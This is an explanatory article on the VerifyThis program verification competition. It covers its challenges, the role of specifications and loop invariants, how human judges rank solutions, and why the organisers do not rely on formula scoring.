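# Human-judged program verification challenges: VerifyThis and the limits of automatic scoring

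## What is VerifyThis, and what does a verification proof establish?

VerifyThis is a competition in program verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving mathematically that software does what it should. Teams of one or two people receive a problem in ordinary language, usually a short algorithm with a description of what it should achieve. They turn the description into a specification, a precise logical statement of what the program must do, then write the program in a language of their choice and prove that it meets the specification. The proof must pass a verifier, a program that reads the code and specification together and checks whether the code provably meets the specification.

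A test runs a program on one input, while a proof can cover every permitted input, even when there are infinitely many. Engineers have used verification where software failures can kill people. Klebanov, Müller and colleagues note in *The 1st Verified Software Competition* that SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for verification, has been used in work on the Eurofighter Typhoon and the Lockheed Martin C-130J.

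A verifier cannot, however, check whether the specification states what the problem asked for. At VerifyThis, the same team writes both the code and the specification, and a proof can be valid even if the specification is bad. Human judges therefore read what each team has written.

### Finding a maximum

The first event in the series took place in Turin in October 2011, and its opening challenge gave teams an hour to verify nine lines of code. The input is a non-empty array of integers, that is, a row of numbers whose positions count up from 0. Teams had to show that the method returns the position, or index, of a largest element. The code appears in the competition report by Bormer, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2012), *The COST IC0701 Verification Competition 2011*:

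```
int max(int[] a) {
  int x = 0;
  int y = a.length - 1;
  while (x != y) {
    if (a[x] <= a[y]) x++;
    else y--;
  }
  return x;
}
```

Two markers, `x` and `y`, start at the two ends of the array. Each pass of the loop compares the elements under them and drops one that cannot be needed: `x++` moves the left marker one place to the right, `y--` moves the right marker one place to the left. When the markers meet, one candidate remains. On the array [3, 7, 5] the run looks like this:

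| Moment | x | y | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 | 3 ≤ 5 is true | drop the 3; x becomes 1 |
| After one pass | 1 | 2 | 7 ≤ 5 is false | drop the 5; y becomes 1 |
| After two passes | 1 | 1 | none, since x = y | return 1 |

Index 1 holds the 7, so the answer is right. Most programmers would instead scan the array and remember the largest element so far. The version here uses "search by elimination". The University of Scranton's course page *Search by Elimination* explains that one value alone never shows whether it is the maximum, but comparing two values always lets the program rule one out. The organisers chose this version because the argument for its correctness is short and slightly unfamiliar.

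A specification of such a method has two halves. The precondition is what must hold before the code runs, and the postcondition is what the code then guarantees when it finishes. Ernst, Huisman and colleagues, in *VerifyThis*, a paper on the competition's first years, give both for this challenge. Write |a| for the length of the array and r for the index that the method returns:

- Precondition: the array exists, and |a| > 0.
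- Postcondition: for every i with 0 ≤ i < |a|, a[i] ≤ a[r].

The precondition is needed because, with an empty array, `x` would start at 0 and `y` at −1. Since the two differ, the loop would begin and try to read a[0], which does not exist. Filliâtre's *Find the maximal element in an array* also adds 0 ≤ r < |a| to the postcondition, which the shorter version omits, so that callers know the result is a valid index.

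### The invariant and the termination measure

The table above covers one array of length three. A proof has to cover arrays of every length, and so it cannot follow the loop pass by pass. It relies on a loop invariant instead, a statement that is true before and after every pass. Some verifiers can work out simple invariants for themselves, but usually a person has to supply them. Two are enough here:

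1. 0 ≤ x ≤ y < |a|. The markers stay inside the array and never cross.
2. For every index i to the left of x or to the right of y, a[i] ≤ a[x] or a[i] ≤ a[y]. No dropped element exceeds both of the elements under the markers.

The second statement remains true after each pass of the loop. Suppose a[x] ≤ a[y], so that `x` moves. Every element dropped earlier was at most a[x] or at most a[y], so all of them are at most a[y], as is a[x], the element dropped now. Since `y` has not moved, the statement still holds. If a[x] > a[y], the same argument works with the markers exchanged. When the loop ends, x = y, so "a[i] ≤ a[x] or a[i] ≤ a[y]" reduces to a[i] ≤ a[x] for every dropped element. The only element never dropped is a[x] itself, so a[x] is at least as large as every element in the array, which is the postcondition.

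A failed proof can mean that the annotation is wrong, not the code. The team using KeY, a verifier for Java, lost some time by first assuming that a dropped element would be no larger than *both* marked elements. The correct invariant requires only that it be no larger than one *or* the other. In the array [2, 1, 3], for example, the first pass compares 2 with 3 and drops the 2, which leaves the markers on 1 and 3, and 2 is larger than 1. A verifier would therefore reject the team's first invariant even though the program is correct.

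Teams wrote the invariant in different ways, which surprised the organisers. The revised invariant from the team using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, was that any element larger than both a[x] and a[y] lies strictly between the markers. The team using the KIV system instead stated that the maximum of the whole array is still in the remaining search space. Any of these invariants is acceptable, because an invariant is there to support the proof and a caller of the method never needs to see it.

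So far, nothing rules out a loop that runs forever, and a method that never returns trivially satisfies any postcondition. A termination measure rules this out. It is a whole number that decreases with every pass and cannot drop below zero. Here the measure is y − x. For [3, 7, 5] it takes the values 2, 1, 0, and for an array of length n the loop makes exactly n − 1 passes.

### What the verifier checks and what it assumes

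From the annotated program a verifier generates proof obligations, the individual logical statements it must establish for the whole proof to succeed. For the maximum search they amount to the following:

- On entry, with x = 0 and y = |a| − 1, the precondition implies both invariants.
- If the invariants hold and x ≠ y, they hold again after one pass.
- If the invariants hold and x = y, the postcondition follows.
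- Each pass lowers y − x, which stays at or above zero.
- Every read of a[x] and a[y] falls inside the array.

Some tools send these formulas to a separate automatic prover. Dafny, for example, usually uses Z3, a program that decides whether formulas of logic and arithmetic can be true. Other tools let a person guide the proof by hand when the automation gets stuck, which rarely happened in this case. Bormer and colleagues record that four of the six teams in Turin proved the full postcondition. KeY needed about ten seconds of computing time. The Dafny team had its first solution 15 minutes into the hour. The Why3 team, which had only one member, took roughly 15 minutes for a version in Why3's own language and another 15 for one in Java. One of the other two teams used jStar, whose developers had added support for reasoning about arrays only the day before.

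If the verifier proves all the obligations, then for every array that satisfies the precondition, the method stops and returns an index that satisfies the postcondition. This is a strong conclusion, but it depends on several things the verifier did not prove.

One assumption is the precondition that the array is not empty. The caller must ensure this, and a program that calls `max` needs its own proof.

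Another assumption is that the mathematical model matches the machine. Java integers, unlike mathematical ones, wrap around to negative values when they grow too large. The KeY team checked for such overflows in this challenge, to show that it was possible, but not in the others. The KIV team first verified the algorithm on idealised arrays with natural numbers as indices. After the event, it repeated the proof on compilable Java and also showed that the program never reads outside the array. The assumptions also depend on the language. Marché's *FoVeOOS'11 Competition* presents the same method in C, where the precondition had to state that the memory from position 0 to the last position is valid. This was necessary because a C function receives an array's address and length separately, and nothing in the language guarantees that they match.

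The verifier may also be unsound, meaning that it contains a mistake that lets it accept a false proof. Huisman, Klebanov and Monahan take this possibility seriously in *On the Organisation of Program Verification Competitions*, but they worry more about the specification.

Suppose a team had kept only Filliâtre's extra clause, 0 ≤ r < |a|, as its postcondition. The method would pass, but so would one that ignores the array and always returns 0. A specification like this, which is true of the right program but also of wrong ones, is called weak. The sixth team in Turin provides a real example of a partial proof, and was open about its limits. For the Turin challenges it proved only termination, using AProVE, an automatic tool for analysing the termination and complexity of programs. AProVE showed in under five seconds, without human help, that the loop stops. That result is correct, but it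 doesn't show that the method finds a maximum. A successful proof solves the problem only if the specification is adequate, meaning that it captures what was actually wanted, and the proof's success is no evidence that it does.

### How the onsite competition works

The onsite competition has kept much the same format for years, with three 90-minute challenges on a single day. Organisers present the problems in natural language, often with pseudocode, a sketch of the algorithm that isn't tied to a programming language. They impose no formal specification, partly because the tools have incompatible specification languages and partly because finding a suitable logical form for the requirement is a large part of the task. Ernst and colleagues describe this step as often the key to a solution. Even "this array is sorted" has two natural versions: each element is at most the next, or each element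 is at most every later one. The two are equivalent, but deriving the second from the first takes a proof by induction, and a team that starts from the less convenient version may run out of time.

The first challenge is usually a warm-up on an array, such as finding its maximum. The second tends to involve the heap, the part of memory where programs keep linked structures such as lists and trees. These are much harder to reason about, because the specification must also include the condition that the links form a tree without cycles. In 2011 the second challenge was to find the maximum of a tree, and only the KIV team finished within the 90 minutes allowed. The KeY team later completed a proof that took over 200 manual interactions. Since 2015 the third challenge has typically dealt with concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once and can interfere with one another. Not every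 tool can handle concurrency, so the organisers always include a sequential version.

Within a challenge, the tasks get harder step by step. *VerifyThis 2019* (Dross, Furia and colleagues, 2020) documents the challenges from that year's event in Prague. The first was based on a sorting algorithm from the standard compiler for the Haskell language. The algorithm begins by cutting a sequence into stretches that only rise or only fall. For example, 1, 4, 7, 3, 3, 5, 9 splits into 1 4 7, then 3 3, then 5 9 (a stretch of equal numbers counts as falling). Teams first had to prove that the list of cutting points is not empty, starts at the beginning of the sequence, finishes at the end and stays within bounds. Next they had to prove that every stretch rises or falls throughout, and last, that no stretch could be one element longer. The second part covered the sorting itself, including a proof that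 the output contains the same elements as the input. The organisers did not expect anybody to finish both parts in the time slot. They wanted beginners to manage the early steps and experts to have something left to do.

Teams may use any verifier, and by early 2019 they had entered with 21 tools. Dafny was the most popular with twelve teams, ahead of Why3 with nine and KeY with seven. Most entrants have helped to build the tool they use, and the 2012 rules allowed them to modify it during the event, provided they said so. The same rules permitted internet access but not searching for solutions. Outsiders also compete. In 2016, when the host conference met in Eindhoven, a group of local bachelor's students read about the competition, taught themselves the basics of Dafny and entered.

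Ninety minutes is very little time for a proof, but the organisers defend the limit. Huisman and colleagues argue that anyone with a verifier and a few free hours can repeat a small challenge, and that in a longer project verification effort is hard to separate from teaching, sleep and other work. They concede that small challenges hardly test what large projects need, such as keeping a proof up to date while the software changes. Their case is strongest if the aim is to compare how usable the tools are, which is one of VerifyThis's two stated aims. The other is to bring people in the field together. The second day serves both aims, as teams explain their solutions to each other and to the judges, who assess correctness, completeness and elegance.

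### From Edinburgh to Turin

The model for VerifyThis was an informal contest in Edinburgh in August 2010, at VSTTE, a conference on verified software. Natarajan Shankar of SRI International and Peter Müller of ETH Zurich set five problems. Participants had four hours to think without using their tools, then two hours to work with them. Eleven teams of up to three people submitted 19 complete or partial solutions, and the organisers announced no winner. Klebanov and colleagues explain that the aim was to let researchers show the strengths of their tools without suffering for the weaknesses.

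Two of the entrants, Vladimir Klebanov and Rosemary Monahan, joined Marieke Huisman to organise the 2011 event in Turin on the afternoon before another verification conference. They kept teams of up to three but gave each challenge its own time slot to make comparisons between tools more exact. Six teams came, each with a different tool. The name VerifyThis dates from the following year's event in Paris, which also cut the maximum team size to two and introduced interviews with judges, according to *VerifyThis 2012* (Huisman, Klebanov and Monahan, 2015). In April 2014 a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science, hosted a joint session of VerifyThis and SV-COMP, a competition for fully automatic verifiers. The challenge came from a bug in the Linux kernel. The automatic tools found the bug easily, but most had difficulty proving the fixed program correct. Since 2015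 VerifyThis has been part of ETAPS, a group of European software conferences.

The VerifyThis website describes the event as annual since 2011, except for 2020, but the organisers' own numbering implies a second missing year. The 2019 event in Prague was the eighth, the one announced for 2021 was the ninth, and the 2026 event is listed as the fourteenth in VerifyThis' *Call for Problems*. If 2020 were the only gap, 2026 would be the fifteenth. The other missing year is 2013, for which the website lists no venue.

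The competition returned to Turin for its fourteenth edition on 11 and 12 April 2026. Teams could also take part remotely. In the call for participation, *VerifyThis 2026*, Ayoun (2026) kept the limit of two people per team and allowed AI tools as long as teams named them. The call for problems had given the length of a round as 60 to 120 minutes. According to the French laboratory LMF, 24 teams took part, four times as many as in 2011. Jean-Christophe Filliâtre, whose solution to the maximum search appears above, won the prize for the best one-person team.

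### Competitions that run without judges

Most competitions between verification tools need no interviews, because the organisers settle the properties beforehand. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the latest edition of SV-COMP, the largest of these competitions, had 36,402 tasks in C, each consisting of a program, a property and the expected answer. The C tasks use only six properties, among them that the program terminates, that its signed integers never overflow and that it uses memory safely. Scripts run every verifier on the relevant tasks, with up to 15 minutes of processor time for each, and compare its answer with the stored one. No person guides the tool during the run. A correct "true" earns 2 points and a correct "false" earns 1, though in many categories only if a second tool confirms the supporting evidence. A false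 alarm loses 16 points, and declaring a faulty program correct loses 32. The maximum search could be used in such a contest unchanged, as a termination or overflow task. To test whether it returns a largest element, the organisers would first have to write that requirement into the program as a formal check, the same for every entrant. At VerifyThis, each team writes its own formal statement of the requirement, and there is no stored answer to compare it with.

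## How do the judges decide, and why do they not use a formula?

The judges have no stored answer to compare against, so they read each solution and talk to the team that wrote it. At the 2019 event in Prague, thirteen teams competed on the first day and the organisers judged them on the second.

At the end of each 90-minute slot, every team emailed in its files, finished or not, and the judges assessed those versions. Some teams also sent a fuller version later, often because they had finished the proof in the break. Ernst and colleagues explain that this later version served as evidence of how close the team had come to finishing.

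Each team also filled in a questionnaire. Dross and colleagues, who organised the event, asked whether the program departed from the pseudocode, whether the specification covered basics such as memory safety, and whether the proof relied on simplifying assumptions. They also asked how much human effort the solution had taken and how long the team would need to finish it. Because the questionnaire covered the basic facts, they could spend the interviews on whatever the participants found most relevant.

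Each interview lasted 20 to 30 minutes, or between 4 and 6.5 hours in total for thirteen teams. The team went through its solutions and pointed out what it had and had not verified. The organisers considered merging the interviews with the teams' presentations to one another, which ran at the same time, but kept them separate so that participants could talk freely.

Afterwards the judges conferred in private, with the questionnaires as a framework and their interview notes as a supplement. They used no fixed quantitative scoring. They settled on six prizes in four categories:

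| Category | Winners |
|---|---|
| Best overall team | The Refiners (using Isabelle) |
| Best student team | Mergesort (Why3); Sophie & Wytse (VerCors) |
| Most distinguished tool feature | Bashers, for an Isabelle library that models concurrency; VerCors T(w/o)o, for a way of modelling sparse matrices |
| Tool used by most teams | Viper (three teams) |

Isabelle is a proof assistant. A person builds the proof with some automated help, and the program checks every step. VerCors verifies concurrent programs using another verifier, Viper, in the background. Only Viper's prize could have come from a simple count, and even then the judges had to decide whether to include two of its three teams, which had used it only through VerCors.

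The judges do not rank the teams below the winners, so their procedure only has to be reliable near the top. Ernst and colleagues write that the winner is often fairly easy to pick, and that the judges are relieved not to have to order the rest. The award categories also change from year to year. According to VerifyThis' *Latest Awards*, the organisers added one in 2026 for the most impressive use of AI, which is hard to imagine scoring with a formula.

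### The criteria

Correctness, completeness and elegance are only the official short list. Huisman, Monahan and colleagues, in *VerifyThis 2018*, give a longer list of six criteria, and Huisman, Klebanov and colleagues (2016), in *VerifyThis 2015*, explain how the judges had applied the same six three years earlier. A program could record something about most of them:

| Criterion | What a program could record | What needs a person |
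|---|---|---|
| Correctness | whether the verifier accepts the proof | whether the specification is adequate |
| Completeness | how many tasks have an accepted proof | whether the team proved the task that the organisers set, and how much of an unfinished proof is missing |
| Readability | the length of the specification | whether another expert can follow it |
| Effort and time | minutes spent on programming, specifying and proving | whether the time went on the problem or on the tool's quirks |
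| Automation | the number of manual proof steps and hints | whether a hint is routine or contains the key idea |
| Novelty | almost nothing | whether a technique is new and useful |

In practice the judges have collected little of the data in the middle column. In 2015 the organisers encouraged teams to record their screens, which would have shown exactly where the time went, but as far as the organisers know, only the KIV team did so. The judges relied on the interviews instead, and used the number of questions they had to ask about a formalisation as a rough guide to its readability. They also deliberately leave out some things they could count. Ernst and colleagues say that judges generally do not penalise loop invariants and other auxiliary annotations, because a tool that needs many of them has already slowed its team down.

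The six criteria do not carry equal weight. The 2015 judges treated correctness as essentially a yes-or-no matter and considered only solutions whose formalisation was correct. They would therefore reject a proof of the wrong statement, even if it was readable and fully automatic. Checking the formalisation is also the part of the judging that depends most on a human reader.

The opening challenge at VerifyThis 2015 concerned "relaxed prefixes". A pattern is a relaxed prefix of a list if the list starts with the pattern, or would do so after one element is removed from the pattern. For example, 1, 2, 3 is a relaxed prefix of 1, 3, 2, 3, because the pattern without the 2 is 1, 3. Eleven teams submitted solutions, and the judges accepted only the Why3 team's as correct and complete. The difficulties were mainly in the specifications. Several teams forgot the case in which the list is shorter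 than the pattern, or the case in which the method returns "false". The second omission is easy to make and serious, because a method that always returns "false" satisfies a postcondition that covers only the answer "true".

### Two ways to state that an array is sorted

The organisers' main argument against a formula is that correctness depends on the specification. Dross and colleagues point out that different formalisations of the same requirement can make the proof drastically easier or harder. Two teams may both have proofs that their verifiers accept, but have done different amounts of work or proved different things.

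The two versions of "this array is sorted" that Ernst and colleagues discuss are the simplest example. For an array a of length n, they read:

- Neighbours: a[i] ≤ a[i+1] for every i with 0 ≤ i < n − 1.
- All pairs: a[i] ≤ a[j] for all i and j with 0 ≤ i < j < n.

The all-pairs version implies the neighbours version by taking j = i + 1. The other direction follows by induction on the distance between the two positions. If they are one apart, the claim is the neighbours version itself. If a[i] ≤ a[j] holds, the neighbours version gives a[j] ≤ a[j+1], so a[i] ≤ a[j+1], which is the claim for a distance one greater.

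A paper proof would leave this argument out, but in a verifier it can decide whether the proof succeeds. Suppose a program searches a sorted array for the number 40 and finds 25 in the middle. It can discard the left half only if every element there is at most 25. The all-pairs version gives this fact directly. A team that chose the neighbours version must notice that a lemma is missing, then state and prove it.

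The example only partly supports the organisers' argument. The two versions are equivalent, so a judge can accept either, and a machine can check the equivalence once somebody has proved it. The Refiners proved a similar equivalence after the 2019 event. They had defined rising and falling sequences recursively, and someone commented that a definition by positions might be more readable, so their published solution, *Theory Challenge1A* in the Archive of Formal Proofs, includes a proof that the two definitions agree. The sortedness example does show that proof length and working time are poor measures of merit, because both can depend on a choice between two equally good definitions. A harder problem is needed to show teams proving different things.

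### The monotonic-segments challenge

The opening challenge in Prague was about cutting a sequence into rising and falling segments. The challenge sheet, VerifyThis' *Monotonic Segments and GHC Sort* (2019), formally defines every required property. It describes the optional advanced property, maximality, only in English, as the requirement that no segment remain monotonic (rising or falling throughout) when extended by one element. The organisers left the formal version open so that each team could choose one that suited its solution.

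That sentence is less clear than it looks. The split of 1, 4, 7, 3, 3, 5, 9 described earlier is one of the sheet's own examples:

1 4 7 | 3 3 | 5 9

Extending a segment to the right always makes it non-monotonic, as 1 4 7 3 and 3 3 5 show. But extending the middle segment to the left gives 7 3 3, which never rises and so counts as falling. Taken literally, then, the sentence is false for both the organisers' own example and the algorithm they handed out. They presumably meant extension to the right.

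Dross and colleagues report that the teams that dealt with maximality had no trouble formalising it, and typically stated it twice, once for each end of the segment. The literal statement about the left end is false for the given algorithm, so no sound verifier could have accepted a proof of it. Any team that completed a proof for that end must have proved something narrower than the English sentence.

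The Refiners' published version has a different gap. It requires that the segments joined together give back the input, that each one rises or falls throughout, and that none is empty. For maximality, it requires that either a segment rises and the first element of the next segment would not continue the rise, or the segment falls and that element would not continue the fall.

A program that cuts every sequence into single elements would satisfy all of this, because a segment with one element counts as both rising and falling. Take the sequence 1, 2, cut into [1] and [2]. For [1], the first alternative fails because the 2 would continue a rise, but the second holds because the 2 would not continue a fall, and only one has to hold. [1] therefore passes, even though it is not maximal, since 1, 2 rises. A small change fixes this by requiring both that the next element not continue the rise whenever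 a segment rises, and that it not continue the fall whenever a segment falls.

The Refiners' program cuts sequences correctly, and Isabelle checked every step of the proof, but the theorem is weaker than the task required. The team polished this version after the event, so the judges may have seen a different definition. Still, the team had won the competition and was now working without a time limit.

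A specification that is too strong is much easier to notice, because the proof fails. Two teams wrongly assumed that rising and falling segments must alternate. The sequence 6 3 4 2 5 3 7, for example, begins with the falling segments 6 3, 4 2 and 5 3. The Viper team tried to change the algorithm to force the alternation and ran into difficulties. The KIV team could not finish in time either. They explain in KIV's *VerifyThis Competition 2019* that the problem became simpler once they had corrected the mistake, and that the proof then took half an hour.

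The judges considered two of the thirteen solutions complete and correct: one by The Refiners and one by a one-person team using OpenJML, a verifier for Java. Another team missed a few crucial invariants, five made substantial progress, and five got less far. Some of the differences came from the tools. The two teams using the proof assistant Coq had to prove that every recursive function terminates. Verifying C code meant spending a good part of the time showing that different regions of memory do not overlap, which teams using higher-level languages could assume. The team using mCRL2, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, could handle only lists of a fixed length, and mostly used lists of up to four elements.

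The top group also shows how much discretion the judges had. The Refiners ran out of time before finishing the proof of maximality, though they had solved most of the second part, on sorting. The judges still counted their solution as complete. Some of the five teams with "substantial progress" were in that group because they had skipped maximality. Perhaps the judges gave the Refiners credit for their work on sorting, which would be reasonable. A formula would have needed a weight for the optional task before anyone knew how the teams would divide their time.

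### Correct proofs about incorrect programs

The second challenge in Prague produced a more awkward problem for anyone who wants to award marks by task. For each element of a sequence, the program had to find the nearest earlier position that holds a smaller value. Positions count from 1, and the answer 0 means that no such position exists. For the sequence 4 7 8 1 2 the answers are 0 1 2 0 4. Teams had three statements to prove:

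1. Each answer is smaller than the position it belongs to.
2. If the answer is a real position, the value there is smaller.
3. No value between the two positions is smaller.

Only statement 3 excludes a program that always answers 0. The program satisfies statement 1 because 0 is smaller than every position, and statement 2 never applies because the program never returns a real position.

Three teams came close to this. Both Coq teams wrote a program that removed a value from a list of candidates when it should only have looked at it. Neither team noticed, because the mistake did not affect statements 1 and 2, and one of them proved both statements. The Refiners wrote a program that never found a smaller value to the left of any element. They too proved statements 1 and 2, and realised their mistake only while revising the solution after the competition.

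With one mark per statement, an incorrect program could earn two out of three, the same as a correct program whose author ran out of time. Giving marks only for complete solutions would avoid this, but it would have left most teams in Prague with nothing. Only two teams there completed the second challenge, one for each of its two parts, and nobody completed the third.

The episode also reflects poorly on the human judges. The Refiners won the overall prize, and the interview seems not to have revealed their mistake. A judge who has half an hour per team to cover three challenges in an unfamiliar notation will miss some errors.

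### What a proof about concurrency assumes

Concurrency makes solutions still harder to compare, because the verifier works with a model of how a program's parts interleave. The third challenge of 2018 concerned an array-based queue lock. A lock lets only one thread, or running part of a program, use a shared resource at a time. In this one, N threads share a counter and an array of N true-or-false entries, of which only entry 0 starts as true. A thread requesting the lock reads the counter and raises it by one in a single indivisible step. The value it read, modulo N, is its ticket. The thread then waits until the entry for its ticket is true. When it releases the lock, it sets that entry to false and the next one to true, returning to entry 0 after the last.

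With three threads, the tickets are 0, 1 and 2. The thread with ticket 0 enters at once, and when it leaves, entry 1 becomes true and the thread with ticket 1 can enter. Teams had to prove that two threads never hold the lock at the same time. Two further tasks were to prove that threads get the lock in the order they requested it, and that every request eventually succeeds.

The counter returns to 0 after its largest value, and the organisers told teams to assume that this value is one less than a multiple of N. Without that assumption, two threads could hold the lock at the same time. For example, suppose there are three threads and the counter runs from 0 to 255. A thread that reads 255 gets ticket 0, because 255 is divisible by 3, and the next thread reads 0 and also gets ticket 0. A team that models the counter as an unlimited integer never has to consider this case.

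More depends on what counts as one step, because threads can interfere only between steps. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared number that starts at 0. If reading, adding and writing are separate steps, both threads can read 0 before either writes, and the result is 1. If the whole addition is one step, the result is always 2. A proof that the result is 2 therefore succeeds only in a model that treats the addition as one step.

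The entries for the lock challenge differed in this respect. Several teams described each thread as a machine that moves between a few states. According to the 2018 report by Huisman and colleagues, the KeY and Isabelle teams used three states per thread, the Viper team four and the Why3 team seven. Both VerCors teams worked with threads directly, but added extra protection against simultaneous access to the program they had received. A VerCors entry and a Why3 entry proved for the general case that two threads never hold the lock together. Another entry used CIVL, which like mCRL2 explores all runs up to a size limit. It proved both this property and that threads get the lock in order, but only for a bounded number of threads and a fixed largest counter value. It is not obvious how to weigh a general proof of one property against a bounded proof of two.

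Ernst and colleagues cite this challenge to explain why they need interviews. To tell whether a solution captures the requirement, a judge has to know how fine-grained the tool's model is, how its synchronisation works, and what a proof in that tool implies. They think judges can learn this only by talking with the team. The judges had already met this problem in 2015, when they received five concurrent programs for computing a greatest common divisor. The steps that teams treated as indivisible ranged from a single memory access to a whole pass of the loop.

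Still, the organisers partly created this difficulty. They could prescribe one model, for instance one in which every read and every write is a separate step, but they let teams adapt the problem to their tools because many could not take part otherwise. That freedom makes a conversation necessary at least as much as the nature of proof does.

### Contests that did award points

Other organisers have used something close to a formula. In November 2011 an online contest gave teams 48 hours to solve five problems worth 600 points in total. Filliâtre, Paskevich and Stump (2012), in *The 2nd Verified Software Competition*, report 29 submissions and six medals, which went to two teams with 600 points, two with 595 and two with 590. The organisers had also planned for weak specifications. In the last problem the program had to return the length of the shortest path through a network, and a team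 that proved only that *some* path of that length exists received part of the points.

The points scheme made the totals transparent, but a person still decided whether a team had earned each item, and the top teams ended in ties. Filliâtre and colleagues proofread the code and specifications, then installed the tools and inserted errors to see what happened. They state that nobody can judge the adequacy of a specification mechanically.

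Inserting errors into a program is a partial check on its specification. If the verifier still accepts the proof after someone has damaged the program, the specification probably doesn't cover the damaged part. Huisman and colleagues also mention this possibility in their 2012 paper on organising competitions, but they advise against rerunning every solution, mainly because installing so many tools is a lot of work. A failed rerun also doesn't show that the specification would have caught the error, because in a proof assistant a proof can break when its steps no longer fit the program, even if the specification still holds. This happened in Prague when The Refiners corrected their program for the second challenge. Statements 1 and 2 were still true, but only the proof of statement 1 went through unchanged.

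The 2022 competition in Munich is a more direct test, because the judges there both kept marks and had the last word. Farrell, Lammich and colleagues, in *VerifyThis 2022 Program Verification Competition*, describe a marking sheet with one mark for each verified task and half a mark for a partial result. Seventeen teams submitted solutions. The two teams that matter most here were Team CIVL, consisting of Stephen Siegel alone, and Acid Jazz, two students using Viper:

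| Challenge | Tasks | Team CIVL | Acid Jazz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing a cloud of points | 5 | at most 1.5 | at most 1.5 |
| Sorting by merging | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Hash table without locks | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The limit in the first row is 1.5 because the best score was 2 and three other teams achieved it. So Team CIVL had at least 10 marks, Acid Jazz had at most 7.5, and no other team could have overtaken Team CIVL. Yet Acid Jazz won, and Team CIVL shared second place.

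The judges used the marks to see which teams had solved the most tasks, then compared the solutions more closely. CIVL had verified the hash table for two threads, each making two insertions. Viper could verify tasks completely, but on an abstract model rather than a full implementation of the algorithm. Farrell and colleagues write that both approaches have advantages and drawbacks, and that the judges had to consider these to understand how deep a solution was. They also report that a team called Soundproof ranked highest on the sorting challenge, although its score there cannot have been above 2.5. The judges may have departed from the marks within that challenge too, or the report may contain an error.

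Giving half marks for results that hold only up to a size limit would make the formula match the judges' decision, but the discount would be arbitrary. Team CIVL's ten marks from the last two challenges would fall to five, and Acid Jazz would keep its six. However, a check on two threads would get the same discount as a check on twenty, and abstract models would need a separate discount. Someone would also have to read each solution to find out which discount applied.

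Partial marks raise a similar difficulty. When Dross and colleagues analysed all 21 challenges from seven competitions to find out what makes a problem hard, they used the share of teams that solved each challenge completely. They left out partial solutions because "partially correct" has no sharp boundary, and judges could reasonably disagree about where to draw it. Most solutions at VerifyThis are partial, so any scoring scheme would have to rely largely on the kind of data the organisers did not trust for their own statistics.

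The argument against a formula therefore holds in a limited form. Organisers can add up marks, and doing so helped in Munich, but they have not found a way to award the marks, or to weigh one kind of proof against another, without reading the solutions. This applies to contests in which teams choose their own tools and write their own specifications. If everyone had to prove the same formal statement in the same language, a program could do much more of the scoring, but teams would no longer have to find the statement themselves.

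### Biases and proposed remedies

The organisers acknowledge weaknesses in their method. Dross and colleagues write that their background, knowledge and expectations may have influenced the result, though they tried to keep an open mind about approaches they had not foreseen. Ernst and colleagues add that teams naturally talk about the best parts of their work, that judges prefer the technology they know, and that everything has to happen in one long day.

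The field is also small. Marieke Huisman was both an organiser in 2019 and a member of VerCors T(w/o)o, which won one of the prizes for a tool feature. The competition allows this. Since 2016 a steering committee has invited two new organisers each year, who take full responsibility for the judging so that committee members can compete. The rotation is also supposed to prevent a lasting bias towards one technique, but it means that many judges are doing the job for the first time.

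Ernst and colleagues contacted about 80 participants and received 16 replies, ten from people who develop verification tools and one from somebody who had never competed. All said they had enjoyed the challenges, and nearly all liked the exchange with colleagues, but they were less enthusiastic about the discussions with the jury. The survey is weak evidence for anything more than that. People with fond memories are more likely to answer, and the questions dealt with the respondents' background, the state of the tools and the personal benefits of taking part, so the replies do not show whether the judges chose the right winners.

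Ernst and colleagues discuss several ways of making the competition fairer or more informative:

- **Forms.** Each team answers standard questions about what it specified, what it proved and why the rest is missing.
- **Sealed hints.** The organisers put the key invariants in an envelope, which a team may open when it chooses or halfway through the time.
- **Reproduced solutions.** A team takes another team's solution and rebuilds it with its own tool and method.
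- **Votes.** Participants help to judge the solutions after the presentations, by voting or by scoring.

Of the four proposals, only forms clearly caught on. The organisers suggested them after the 2015 event, used them in 2019 and found them a great help. Teams also filled in a self-assessment in 2022. Judges have made their own notes more systematic too. After the 2018 event, Huisman and colleagues advised future judges to prepare a long list of checkboxes for each problem and extend it during the interviews, so that when they found a new mistake they could check for it in the solutions they had already seen. The 2022 marking sheet took a similar approach. Neither the 2019 nor the 2022 procedure included sealed hints, reproduced solutions or votes, and presentations were separate from the judging in both years.

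A form makes the interviews more consistent, but a team can report only what it knows. The Refiners could have answered every question about their second solution honestly and still described an incorrect program as correct. Sealed hints would instead help teams that have the right specification but are stuck on the proof. They might also favour some tools over others, a worry participants raised in 2015 about giving away invariants. Votes would reduce the influence of a few judges' preferences, but the voters would be competitors with their own tools, and a popular tool would get more votes.

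Of the proposals, having a second team reproduce a solution in another tool comes closest to addressing the real difficulty. Ernst and colleagues intended this mainly to separate the quality of a tool from the skill of its users, but it could also uncover errors in specifications if the second team starts again from the English text. If two teams formalise the same sentence independently and their versions disagree on some input, at least one team has misread the sentence, or it is ambiguous, as the one about maximal segments was. However, reproduction would take far more time than an interview, and a team that merely translated the first team's specification would copy its mistakes.

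## What happened when the 90-minute limit was removed?

In August 2019 the organisers of VerifyThis opened a long-term challenge, in which teams could spend months on one realistic system and nobody would rank the results. Monti (2019), in *VerifyThis Long-term Challenge starts NOW!*, invited researchers to find out how far they could get in six months if they worked together. Some of the five submissions were running prototypes with substantial proofs, but none verified the program the organisers had selected. Most teams had simplified the system greatly before proving anything.

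### Choosing a system

Researchers had tried giving their whole field one problem before, and in *The VerifyThis Collaborative Long Term Challenge*, Huisman, Monti and colleagues compare their project with four earlier ones. At a Dagstuhl seminar in 1995, participants applied their methods to the control system of a steam boiler. The proposers accepted anything from a formal list of requirements to an executable program, so that participants could show each method at its best. Mondex, an electronic cash system for smart cards, became a case study in the specification language Z in 2000, and other groups later redid the study with KeY, KIV and Alloy. In 2003 Tony Hoare proposed a much larger goal, a "verifying compiler" that would check that the programs it compiles are correct. His proposal led to a shared repository of verified software. In 2007 Joshi and Holzmann suggested a verifiable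 filesystem as a smaller step in the same direction, after rejecting the Linux kernel as too large and complex.

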